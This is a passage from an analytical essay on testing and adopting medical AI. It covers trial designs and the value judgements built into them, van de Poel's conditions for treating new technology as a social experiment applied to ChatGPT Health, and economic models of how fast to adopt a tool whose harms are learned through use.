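A clinic in Sweden could reasonably infer that version 2.1 would do about as well as 1.7, or somewhat better, in the same arrangement. This inference relies on old images, so it doesn't show how radiologists would react to the new scores. But it also starts from a real trial, which makes it much stronger than an inference from the images alone. Larsen and colleagues also note that several mammography systems now have a similar AUC, and suggest that accuracy may be reaching a ceiling. If so, the evidence from MASAI will go out of date slowly. Evidence about general-purpose chatbots goes out of date much faster, because a new model may produce different questions and advice.

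Two kinds of trial could shorten the delay. In a *platform trial*, researchers keep one protocol and one comparison group running, and add or drop treatments as they go. Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a steroid, saved lives. A screening programme could do something similar by keeping a group of women on standard reading and adding each major software version as a new arm. This would save the time spent planning a new trial, obtaining approval and recruiting clinics, but it would not shorten the follow-up. RECOVERY counted deaths within 28 days, whereas measuring a two-year interval cancer rate takes two years, and two more software versions may have come out by then.

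The other option is a *randomised rollout*. A hospital group usually cannot install a tool everywhere in one day, so it can let chance decide the order. If 12 hospitals switch over at a rate of two a month, those with the tool can be compared with those without it for about half a year, and no hospital waits much longer than it would have anyway. Sánchez cites a trial of this type, called a stepped-wedge trial, at four stroke centres. An update could also go to a random half of clinics first. This method works well for measuring effects that appear quickly, such as changes in time to treatment or the number of false alarms. It is poor at detecting slow harms because the comparison group soon disappears.

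Cost is a weaker objection to trials for large programmes than for small companies. England has begun a trial of AI-assisted breast screening with nearly 700,000 women over three years, costing £10 million (about $13 million), according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). That is about £14 per woman. American insurers spent £10 million on computer-aided detection roughly every twelve days. A small company with a tool that few hospitals want could not afford such a trial, and nobody could run one for each of the 1,357 devices in Lunde's count. *AI as an intervention* recommends using cheaper methods to decide which tools deserve a trial. One is the silent trial. Another is to estimate from past records how patients would have fared if doctors had followed the model's advice, which works only if the records contain the reasons for the doctors'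 original choices.

Trials of long-term outcomes are therefore too slow and expensive to require for every version of every tool before anyone uses it. A large trial still makes sense when many people will use a tool, when its harms would be slow to appear, and when the way clinicians work with it is likely to outlast any one version. For most updates, a comparison on stored images and a quick randomised rollout would have to be enough. Neither kind of trial solves the problem of tools that change completely every few months and whose harms take years to appear.

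### The values inside a trial

Even a fast, cheap trial would depend on decisions that its results cannot justify. Someone has to choose the endpoint, the margin and the subgroups before the first patient enrols, and each choice is partly a judgment about what matters.

MASAI counted interval cancers. ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish trial, used an AI score to pick out women who might benefit from an extra MRI scan after a clear mammogram. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* gives the trial's primary endpoint as advanced cancer, which included interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm, and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. A 20 mm invasive tumour found at the next screening round would count as a failure in ScreenTrustMRI, because it was already advanced, but not in MASAI, because screening found it. Both definitions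 are sensible, but a tool could do well on one and badly on the other.

The margin is even more plainly a value judgement. AI support passed with a 20% margin but would have failed with a 15% margin on the same data, because the plausible range extended to an 18% increase in interval cancers. A 20% increase would mean about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, or 350 in a programme that screens a million. Whether that is a tolerable risk in return for 44% less reading depends on how short of radiologists the country is, what they would do with the time, and how bad it is for a woman to learn of her cancer late. Statisticians can calculate how many participants a given margin requires, but they have no special authority on how many late diagnoses are acceptable in return for the time saved.

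A trial may also be too small to show whether a system is fair to minorities. If an ethnic minority made up 5% of the women in a trial the size of MASAI, there would be four or five interval cancers in that group in each arm at the observed rates, too few to reveal any but a very large difference. To learn as much about this group as about women in general, researchers would need a trial twenty times as large, or would have to recruit from the group deliberately. They have to decide this at the start, and will do so only if they already think equal performance is important enough to pay for.

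Testing therefore requires some of what value-sensitive design was supposed to supply, and researchers have to get it the way designers do, by talking to the people affected and arguing about which of their concerns should count. The experts who developed DECIDE-AI had to do this even for a checklist. After the first round they dropped two items, both about costs, partly because many of them saw costs as a separate matter.

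Defenders of trials can fairly reply that these choices are at least visible. Researchers publish the endpoint and margin in advance, while the values in a piece of software may be hidden in its training data. A reader who disagrees with the margin can also apply a stricter margin to the published range. The reply is much weaker for endpoints than for margins, because nobody can reanalyse an outcome that the researchers never recorded.

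## On what terms may a technology be tested on the people it affects?

Before researchers test a drug on patients, they normally need an ethics committee's approval and the patients' consent. A company that releases a health chatbot often needs neither, although it too will learn some of the effects only by watching people use the product. Van de Poel has proposed terms for such releases.

He calls a technology experimental if people have had too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in just one respect. After fifty years of nuclear power, people know a lot about running reactors but very little about storing waste safely for up to 10,000 years.

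On this view, releasing an experimental technology is an experiment whether or not anyone calls it one. Avoiding such experiments would require refusing new technology altogether, so the useful question is which ones are acceptable.

### Why consent is not enough

In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as an experiment on society and proposed informed consent as the main test of whether such an experiment is acceptable. Van de Poel gives three reasons why this test fails. Nobody can identify everyone a technology will affect. Even if somebody could, requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto, however much the others stood to gain. And developers cannot tell people about risks that nobody knows yet.

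The veto matters most when people share a risk. Anyone who distrusts nanoparticles in sunscreen can buy another brand, but people who live near a nuclear power station cannot individually opt out of the risk of a meltdown.

Martin and Schinzinger proposed a version of informed consent for cases where nobody can identify the individuals affected. Developers would widely publish the information a rational person would need to decide, and a group representing people with similar interests and exposure to risk would consent on their behalf. Van de Poel asks whether that group has to be unanimous. If it does, any one member can again block the test, and if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that "consent" is still the right word.

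Consent is easier to obtain for a health chatbot than for a power station, because people can decline to use the chatbot without stopping anyone else from using it. But the company cannot tell users how often the chatbot's advice will lead someone with a serious illness to stay at home, because nobody has measured that. Consent alone would also not be enough, since people can knowingly agree to use a product that its maker monitors badly and never improves.

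### From medical codes to sixteen conditions

Van de Poel starts instead from four principles of medical ethics that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard: non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy, and justice. He went through three sets of rules for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American "Common Rule". He labelled each article with the principles that justified it. The four principles covered almost everything except who has to meet an obligation, so he added a label for responsibility. He then worked out what each obligation would mean outside a clinic.

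Some obligations, such as the duty to monitor risks, needed little change. But medical codes also require the expected benefits to outweigh the risks, and nobody can weigh them when some of the risks are unknown. Van de Poel asks only that it be reasonable to expect some benefit to society. The codes also require qualified researchers. A new technology has no single researcher in charge, so he asks for a clear division of responsibilities instead.

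His list omits a few obligations, including the Declaration of Helsinki's rules that researchers register a study publicly and publish its results. Leaving these out seems a mistake, at least for software. The company that runs a chatbot holds most of the data on how people use it, so outsiders can learn little from its studies unless it publishes the results.

The result is sixteen conditions, which the table below applies to a chatbot. Seven concern avoiding harm, four protect autonomy, three protect justice, one concerns benefit and one concerns responsibility. Four of the sixteen need more explanation.

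**Gradual scaling** is supposed to limit harm and improve learning, but these aims can conflict. Suppose a chatbot's advice seriously harms 1 user in 10,000. A release to 1,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of harming anyone, so it would probably not reveal the problem. With 30,000 people the chance is about 95%. A release to 300 million people at once would harm about 30,000 of them. Each step therefore has to be big enough to reveal harms that the previous one could not, and someone has to check the results before the next step.

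**The power to stop** a technology requires both the ability and the willingness to stop it. Bergen's *Reversible Experiments* (2015) adds that people must also be able to undo the technology's bad consequences. He concludes that burying nuclear waste deep underground meets neither condition, because its history has made it hard to abandon and it relies on containing the dangerous material.

**Avoiding lock-in** preserves the practical ability to stop. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* gives the example of early biofuels, which the European Union promoted as green. By the time their drawbacks were known, many member states had an economic interest in them and fiercely resisted policy change.

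**Approval by a democratically legitimate body** takes the place of individual consent. An elected parliament can approve a technology even if some people object. Van de Poel recognises that a majority could then impose unacceptable sacrifices on a minority. He relies on other conditions to prevent this, including the right to withdraw and the fair distribution of risks.

### A public chatbot as an experiment

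In January 2026 OpenAI announced a separate space in ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and fitness apps. The company offered it first to a small group of early users, with a waiting list for others (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). In July it began extending a revised version to adults across the United States (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The verdicts below rest on what the company and independent researchers have published.

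| Condition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *Non-maleficence* | | |
| Try other reasonable ways of learning first | Partly met | Doctors tested it, but OpenAI reported no trial with ordinary users |
| Monitor effects and protect privacy | Unclear | Conversations do not show what happened to the user afterwards |
| Be able and willing to adapt or stop | Partly met | OpenAI has revised the product, but has not said what would make it stop |
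| Contain the risks | Unclear | Researchers disagree about how it handles emergencies |
| Scale up gradually | Partly met | True of medical records, but not of health questions |
| Stay flexible and avoid lock-in | Unclear | Users can disconnect their records, but may come to depend on the service |
| Do not undermine resilience | Unclear | Nobody has shown how people would cope without it |
| *Beneficence* | | |
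| Have reason to expect social benefits | Met | Explaining test results plausibly helps people |
| *Responsibility* | | |
| Divide responsibilities clearly | Unclear | OpenAI runs it, but asks users to verify important information |
| *Respect for autonomy* | | |
| Inform the people involved | Partly met | OpenAI warns of mistakes, but not how often they cause harm |
| Get democratic approval | Unmet | OpenAI made the decision to launch |
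| Give them influence | Partly met | Early users' behaviour changed the design |
| Let them withdraw | Met | Users can disconnect their records or stop using it |
| *Justice* | | |
| Protect vulnerable people | Unmet | Crisis responses were unreliable in tests |
| Distribute risks and benefits fairly | Unclear | It is free, but paying users get a stronger model |
| Reverse harm or compensate for it | Unclear | OpenAI announced no compensation scheme |

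Whether OpenAI scaled up gradually depends on what counts as the experiment. It introduced the connection to medical records in stages, over more than six months. But when it announced the first stage, over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, so the risk that someone follows bad advice was already being tested on a large scale. By July, the weekly figure was above 300 million.

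Before the July launch, more than 260 physicians gave OpenAI feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times in two years. But the British experiment, in which people using chatbots did far worse than the chatbots alone, had shown that expert checks of the answers are not enough. OpenAI could have run a similar experiment on its own product before launching it.

#### Does it recognise an emergency?

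Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published the best-known independent test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, in February 2026. They used 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians, varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and collected 960 responses. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

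The 64 responses behind that result came from only four descriptions of two illnesses, severe asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned asthma. The chatbot never recommended too little urgency in 128 further responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

The format of the test may also have affected the result. The researchers had told the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same four emergency descriptions to six other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026).

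| Format | Responses with too little urgency |
|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions | 17% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 21% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 50% |

All the errors in the free answers were recommendations to get care the same day, which the graders had counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". So "half of emergencies" is not established as a general fact about chatbots. But same-day care may be too late for someone whose inhaler has stopped working, and even the most favourable format produced errors in one response in six. The study also did not test ChatGPT Health, so it cannot show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies safely.

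More recent models may do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded test on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The questions were different, so these figures cannot show how much ChatGPT has improved.

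The evidence on vulnerable users is more worrying. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts, and a banner linking to a crisis line appeared for only four of them. For one description, of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when only symptoms were given, but in none of the 16 when normal laboratory results were added. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 cases, better than the two other models tested. The July release excludes people under 18, but this does not protect suicidal adults.

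#### What did users agree to?

In January OpenAI promised that health information would never pass from the separate space into a user's other chats. By July it had dropped this barrier. Among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations had taken place outside the space, so OpenAI judged that going there was an unnecessary step. ChatGPT can now use connected records in any chat, but it asks permission each time unless the user has chosen to always allow it.

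This could be a good example of learning from use, because the original protection did not fit the way people talk about their health. But the 70% figure measures only where people asked their questions. They may have forgotten the separate space existed, or may not have wanted their records used outside it. OpenAI would have better met Van de Poel's condition about influence if it had put the choice to users and published their answers.

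Lock-in is so far more a risk than a fact. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) describes the product as a bid to become a centre for personal health data. When users disconnect a source, its synced data is deleted within 30 days, but details already in their conversations stay until they delete those too. The original records remain with the hospital, so a competitor could also connect to them. Leaving might become harder if people build up years of useful conversations, or if clinics close their telephone advice lines because patients now ask a chatbot.

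OpenAI mentioned no approval by a public body in either announcement. It could point to rules, written by elected legislatures, that exempt some health software from review, but a general exemption is a weak form of approval for a product the legislators may not have imagined. General laws can still give the public some control. The January release left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and Health Tech World's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026) links their exclusion to their strict privacy laws.

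On fairness, Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race, but their data are consistent with an under-triage rate among Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than among white patients. An injured user may have to go to court for compensation. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* links to a report on a man who is suing OpenAI over allegedly bad medical advice.

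### Is it really an experiment?

Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, argues that "experiment" is misleading here. In a laboratory, the experimenter stands outside the system, sets it up, controls the conditions and decides when to stop. A new technology usually becomes part of a system that includes its operators, its users and the law. The operators and users have their own reasons for acting and may ignore the instructions, go on strike or redesign parts of the system from within, so nobody controls the whole system from outside.

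Being able to stop an experiment is also a limited safeguard, because stopping does not undo the damage already done. A beam that engineers have loaded until it buckles stays bent after they end the test. Sometimes the experiment destroys the means of stopping it, as in the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster. OpenAI could switch off the chatbot but could not restore an advice line that a clinic had closed.

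Kroes considers a looser idea, the "design experiment", in which practitioners keep adjusting a technology as they use it and nobody has full control. This describes a chatbot well, but Kroes points out that if the technology keeps changing during the test, it is no longer clear what anyone has learned, or which version of the technology they learned it about. The February results, for example, do not describe the models OpenAI was offering by July.

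Van de Poel can accept most of Kroes's argument. He already says that such experiments have no clearly identifiable experimenter and that people learn from them by trial and error, which is why he wants responsibilities divided clearly. The argument casts more doubt on whether people can learn reliably from these experiments than on the ethical conditions. If nobody is fully in control, there is more reason to start small. But the argument does weaken the condition about stopping an experiment, which is useful only if somebody has the power to stop it.

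### Could the label excuse careless releases?

A company might welcome the word "experiment", since people expect experiments to fail sometimes. OpenAI said in January that it was starting with a small group "to learn and continue refining the experience". Van de Poel recommends this approach, but a careless company could also claim to follow it.

The philosopher Martin Peterson has criticised treating new technologies as social experiments, most recently in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017). In *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), a reply to an earlier paper by Peterson, van de Poel says Peterson objects that the approach replaces the old question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with a different one.

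The new question is easier to answer. A regulator could reasonably let 10,000 volunteers use a chatbot for three months, even with no idea whether everyone should have it permanently. But after the three months, somebody has to return to the old question and decide whether the results are good enough to continue. The sixteen conditions help with running the experiment, but they don't specify what result would be good enough.

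Calling a technology's introduction an experiment adds duties, if the word is used properly. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation* points out that the word implies people can cancel the experiment, adjust it or withdraw from it. The danger is that a company will use the word without meeting these conditions, and the best protection is probably to have outsiders check.

*New Technologies as Social Experiments* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) contrasts a new cancer drug, which would need years of trials, with the iPhone, which Apple launched without them. It expresses doubt that society will make the political and cultural shift needed to treat digital products more like drugs. The Oxford University Press textbook chapter notes that no institution has formally tested the social-experiment approach, so there is no record of how well it works.

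### When the conditions conflict

Van de Poel treats the conditions as *prima facie* obligations, meaning each is binding unless there is a stronger moral reason against it. He does not rank them, yet they can easily conflict. Closer monitoring of health conversations would reveal more harm but intrude more on privacy. A slower release would limit the damage from a bad chatbot but keep a good one from people who cannot afford a doctor.

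Philosophical Disquisitions asks whether some conditions are essential to any legitimate experiment and whether others may be dropped for the sake of progress. Van de Poel answers that the list of conditions is a framework for argument, not a checklist, and that people should revise it with experience. A formula that settled every case without debate would be another of what Jasanoff calls "technologies of hubris".

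This is reasonable as philosophy, but it leaves a company free to decide that its own reasons for haste outweigh the conditions. Two additions would help without requiring a full ranking of the conditions. First, anyone who overrides a condition could be required to publish the reason. Second, the ability to stop the test could be a minimum that nobody may trade away, because without it people cannot act on what they learn from monitoring.

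### The same conditions at work

*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* (Hosseini, Nyholm and colleagues, 2023) adapts the framework to employers who introduce new technology, with warehouses as the main example. Amazon brought in robots partly to make jobs safer, but between 2016 and 2019 its warehouses with robots had serious injury rates 50% higher than those without. The robots delivered goods faster, so workers had to lift faster and their muscles had less time to rest.

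Van de Poel leaves "harm" and "benefit" fairly open. Hosseini and colleagues specify them using research on work. The harms include loss of freedom, overload, intrusive monitoring and fewer chances to learn. The benefits are a sense of purpose, good relations with colleagues, the use of skills, recognition, and some control over one's own tasks. They suggest involving employees and trade unions in approval, as well as managers and developers.

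Unequal power can make participation less voluntary. An employer may call a tracking device voluntary, but workers may wear it because they do not want to stand out. The right to withdraw is one of the easiest conditions for a public chatbot to meet, but it is much weaker for someone who might lose a job by withdrawing.

Hosseini and colleagues say less about how to proceed. Their summary of the adapted principles, which they say is not exhaustive, leaves out gradual scaling, lock-in and the power to stop. An employer who followed only that summary would know what to protect but could still install the robots everywhere at once.

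Hospitals need both versions, because medical AI affects staff as well as patients. In a colonoscopy unit, van de Poel's conditions would favour trying the tool in one room first and keeping the option of removing it. The workplace version would treat the doctors' possible loss of skill as a harm to them, even if patients did just as well. It would also give the nurses and doctors a say before the hospital signed the contract.

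## How fast should adoption go when harms are learned only through use?

Van de Poel says people should scale up an experimental technology gradually, but he leaves open how gradually. Economists have studied this question with formal models, mostly of AI in general, and their answers conflict. In some models, society should hold back and wait for more information. In others, it should adopt even a technology that looks harmful on average, because using it is the only way to find out whether it is harmful. The answers differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how people learn of a harm and whether they can reverse adoption. A small example can show the effect of each assumption separately.

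### A tool with a 30% chance of being harmful

A hypothetical health service is deciding whether to use a new AI tool over two periods of a few years each. Full adoption is worth +1 per period if the tool is benign and −4 if it is harmful, in whatever units the service uses to compare good and bad outcomes. The service thinks there is a 30% chance that the tool is harmful, so one period of full adoption is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 on average. If the service could never learn more about the tool, it should not use it.

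Now suppose that one period of full adoption shows for certain which kind of tool the service has. The service loses 0.5 on average in the first period. In the second, it keeps the tool only if the tool is benign, which is worth 0.7 on average. The total is a gain of 0.2, slightly better than never adopting. If the service cannot withdraw the tool, it loses 0.5 on average in each period, for a total loss of 1.

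| First-period choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full adoption, reversible | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Full adoption, irreversible | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| 5% pilot that reveals the truth | −0.025 | 0.7 | 0.675 |
| 5% pilot that reveals it with probability *d* | −0.025 | 0.7*d* | 0.7*d* − 0.025 |

A pilot on 5% of patients is easily the best choice if it is sure to reveal the truth, because the service gets all the information for a twentieth of the risk. But if the pilot reveals nothing, the tool still looks bad on average and the service does not adopt it. When that can happen, the pilot is worth less than reversible full adoption if *d* is below about 0.32.

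So the hard case is a tool that the service could still withdraw but whose harm appears only at scale. If the service could not withdraw the tool, full adoption would be ruled out, and even a pilot with a one-in-ten chance of revealing whether the tool is harmful would be better than nothing.

### What waiting is worth

The idea that an irreversible step needs stronger justification comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) concerns choices such as whether to develop a piece of wild land. A government that preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, when it may know more about what the land is worth, but developing it now removes that choice. The value of keeping the choice open is called *option value*, or sometimes quasi-option value.

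Irreversibility can justify delay even when a technology looks good. Suppose the chance of harm is only 15%, so a period of full adoption is worth 0.25 on average. Adopting irreversibly now is worth 0.5 over the two periods. But if the service will learn by the second period whether the tool is harmful, even without adopting it, waiting is worth 0.85, because the service then adopts the tool only if it is benign. The service should therefore wait, even though the tool would probably do good from the first day.

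*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) defines option value in general as the average result of choosing after the news arrives, minus the result of the best choice made on averages alone. Here that is 0.85 − 0.25, or 0.6, which is more than the 0.25 that the service gives up by waiting. Option value can never be negative, and even someone who cares only about averages, and is not especially cautious, would reach the same conclusion.

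The OECD points out that the argument for waiting depends on an opportunity to learn as well as on uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher also stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. If nobody will learn anything until somebody uses the tool, a health service that waits five years will know as little as it does today.

### When knowledge comes with time

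*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to AI across a whole economy. In its model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which is called a "disaster". If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back.

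Let *p* be the current probability that there will ever be a disaster, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if so. Each year without one makes people a little more confident:

- rate of change of *p* = −λ × *p* × (1 − *p*)

In this equation, people learn at the same speed whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mostly for simplicity, though they also think people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is fully rolled out.

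A sector should switch when its immediate gain is greater than the expected loss from getting stuck:

- *N* − *O* > *p* × λ × *s* × *L*

*N* and *O* are what the sector produces with the new and old technologies, *s* is the chance that it cannot switch back, and *L* is the lifetime cost of being stuck with a harmful technology. If *s* is zero, the right-hand side is zero and the sector should switch as soon as the new technology is better, so the reason for delay in this model is irreversibility. This is partly because the model assumes that a disaster is visible the moment it strikes, which lets a sector that can switch back do so before suffering any damage. That assumption does not fit a medical tool that misses cancers for years without anyone noticing.

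To illustrate, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial chance that the new technology leads to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. They set the chance of getting stuck with the new technology at one half, and damages at one to five times a sector's output. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. By their formula, only about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years, when the chance of a disaster has fallen to 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), the published version of the paper, calls the best path "gradual and typically convex", meaning it starts slowly and speeds up later.

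Acemoglu and Lensman's oddest result is that a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly. At 3.8% growth, full adoption takes almost 60 years. This result depends on assuming that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capability, so a better technology does more harm if it goes wrong. In a version in their *Online Appendix* (2024) where the damage stays fixed, faster improvement justifies faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall.

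For medical AI, either assumption could be right, depending on the harm. As a tool gets better at reading scans, harm from its mistakes should shrink. But doctors will also rely on it more, so any harm from their lost skill may grow.

### When knowledge comes only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman's version is what Gans calls "lab learning". In Gans's own model, which also has two periods, people discover a harm only by using the technology. If it is harmful, the chance that anyone notices in the first period equals the share *x* of possible use that has taken place. When nobody notices anything, the probability of harm falls from *p* to

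- *p*(1 − *x*) / (*p*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *p*)

Under this formula, the earlier tool's chance of harm falls only from 30% to 28.9% after a 5% pilot in which no harm appears. It would have to be below 20% for the tool to look worth using, so the pilot has a downside but doesn't change the decision. After a period of full adoption in which no harm appears, the chance of harm is zero.

For this reason, when adoption is reversible, the best policy in Gans's model is to adopt fully or not at all. Let *b* be the benefit per period, *H* the damage if the tool is harmful (here 5, since 1 − 5 = −4), and *w* the weight on the second period relative to the first. Full adoption is worthwhile if *p* is at most (1 + *w*)*b* / (*H* + *wb*). The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus. With equal weight on both periods, the limit is one in three, so the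 service should adopt a tool with a 30% chance of being harmful.

The table shows the best level of use in the first period, as a share of full use, for the same tool under both views of learning and at different chances of harm. "With time" means that people learn by the second period whether the tool is harmful, whatever anyone does.

| Chance of harm | With time, reversible | With time, irreversible | From use, reversible | From use, irreversible |
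|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 71% |
| 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Without learning, the service should adopt a tool fully if the chance of harm is below 20% and otherwise not at all. If adoption can be reversed, learning from use is a reason to adopt more readily. If it cannot, learning from use favours partial adoption. At a 15% chance of harm the service should hold back some use, and at 22% it should try a tool that it would otherwise have refused. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, concludes that there is "no reason to delay" when harms are learned only through use, but this is true only if adoption can be reversed.

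Gans's practical advice is milder than the model. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), a magazine article, recommends more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. In the reversible model, however, a small experiment is the one option never worth choosing. The advice makes sense only if small experiments reveal more for their size than large ones do.

### Should developers have to test first?

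*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that can release its product to everyone or test it first on *n* people. The chance of learning about the product's harms from the test is (*n*/*k*) raised to the power α, where *k* is the number of people at which learning becomes certain. The smaller α is, the more likely a small test is to reveal the harms.

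Suppose *k* is everyone, and take the tool with a 30% chance of harm. If α is 0.1, a test on 5% of patients has a 74% chance of revealing whether the tool is harmful, and the best test would cover about 11% of patients. If α is 0.5, the 5% test has only a 22% chance, and the best test would cover nearly half of all patients. If α is above 1, the best choice is again to release the tool to everyone or to no one, as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) show in the appendix to an earlier version. In the newer version they consider only values below 1, so they always recommend some testing when a product looks too risky to release at once.

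Guerreiro and colleagues also ask who should decide. An unregulated developer releases a tool too widely and too soon because other people bear most of the harm. The usual economic remedy is full liability, which makes the developer pay for the damage. This works if everyone agrees about the risks, but it can fail if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose the tool earns the developer 1 per period, damages would be 5 if it causes harm, and the developer puts the chance of harm at 10% while the regulator puts it at 30%. The developer expects to pay 0.5 in damages and keep 0.5 as profit, so it releases the tool to everyone, even though the regulator expects the release to do more harm than good in each period.

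Liability also fails if the developer cannot pay. In the earlier version, damages cannot exceed the developer's revenue. A developer who agrees that the chance of harm is 30% would then expect to earn 1 and pay 0.3, and so would release the tool without testing it. A tax charged in advance would avoid this, but the right amount depends on what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower their bill.

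Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator first decide whether a product needs a test, then use the results to approve or reject it. They compare this with drug approval. In the 2026 version, they conclude that this policy achieves the best possible outcome. In the earlier version it did not, because developers also chose how novel to make their product and could choose something too risky. Both versions assume that the regulator judges the risks well and that everyone can reverse a release. The case for compulsory tests is weaker if the regulator misjudges the risks.

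Testing need not always be compulsory. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to a restricted group in April 2026. But in Guerreiro and colleagues' own model, developers who test voluntarily are less cautious than society would want.

### A limit on speed

In practice, people learn both from use and from the passage of time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning and assumes that nobody can scale a technology back down. In the model, some side effects become visible only after a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed.

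Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how much use may grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A firm that privately learns of a danger can still go more slowly. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the firm learns or how much risk it is willing to take, and that it is the only rule of this kind that a regulator would never later have reason to abandon.

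This is good support for staged release, especially for products that are hard to withdraw. But a regulator would have to work out the size of the steps from its own estimates of benefit and harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them.

### Which assumptions fit medical tools?

None of these models uses medical data, so the 40 and 60 years in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration can't be used to decide how long a hospital should wait before adopting an X-ray tool. The models' structure does apply to medicine, but how it applies depends on the harm.

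| Harm | What would reveal it | Reasonable pace |
|---|---|---|
| A score underrates some groups of patients | Stored records | Test before anyone uses it |
| Photographs that the software cannot read | A few clinics for a few weeks | Small pilot |
| A serious injury to 1 user in 10,000 | Tens of thousands of users | A series of larger steps |
| Doctors lose unaided skill | Some clinics for several years | Slow expansion with regular checks |
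| Higher prices across a health system | Use throughout a region or payment system | One region first |

Learning about the first harm is much like learning in a lab, except that someone has to run the test because time alone reveals nothing. A pause without testing therefore has only downsides. Gans accepts that testing before release suits drugs and medical treatments, but thinks it catches direct effects and misses those that arise as people adapt to one another.

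Gans's formula underestimates what pilots can reveal about harms to individual patients, because detecting these harms depends on the number of users, not their share of the population. A pilot with 30,000 users would probably reveal an injury that affects 1 in 10,000, and would include only 0.01% of a country of 300 million people. Recognising that the tool caused the injury may take more cases, but it would still not require anything near full adoption.

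The hard case is most likely to occur in the last row of the table. If a note-writing tool changes what insurers pay, or clinics close their telephone advice lines because everyone has a chatbot, a pilot spread thinly over the country will not show it. But *d* depends on a pilot's design as well as its size. If the same 5% of patients all live in one region, the service can see what happens when every clinic there uses the tool. Regional pilots would still miss effects that work through national payment rules or the training of new doctors.

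Even then, full adoption is the better choice only under two conditions that medicine often fails to meet. One is that people withdraw a harmful tool. Suppose a fraction *f* of the harmful use continues into the second period. Full adoption is then worth 0.2 − 1.2*f*. If *f* exceeds one sixth, this is worse than never adopting. Many organisations kept Epic's first sepsis model for years after its replacement came out. The model was weak, not a proven danger, but their continued use of it suggests that keeping *f* below one sixth would be hard.

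The other condition is that wide use reveals the truth. If it does so with probability *m*, and the service stops whenever it remains unsure, full adoption is worth 0.7*m* − 0.5, which is positive only if *m* is above 71%. Most American screening centres used computer-aided detection for years before a large comparison showed how little it helped. Learning from use is a good reason to release a tool only if whoever releases it has arranged to study the results.

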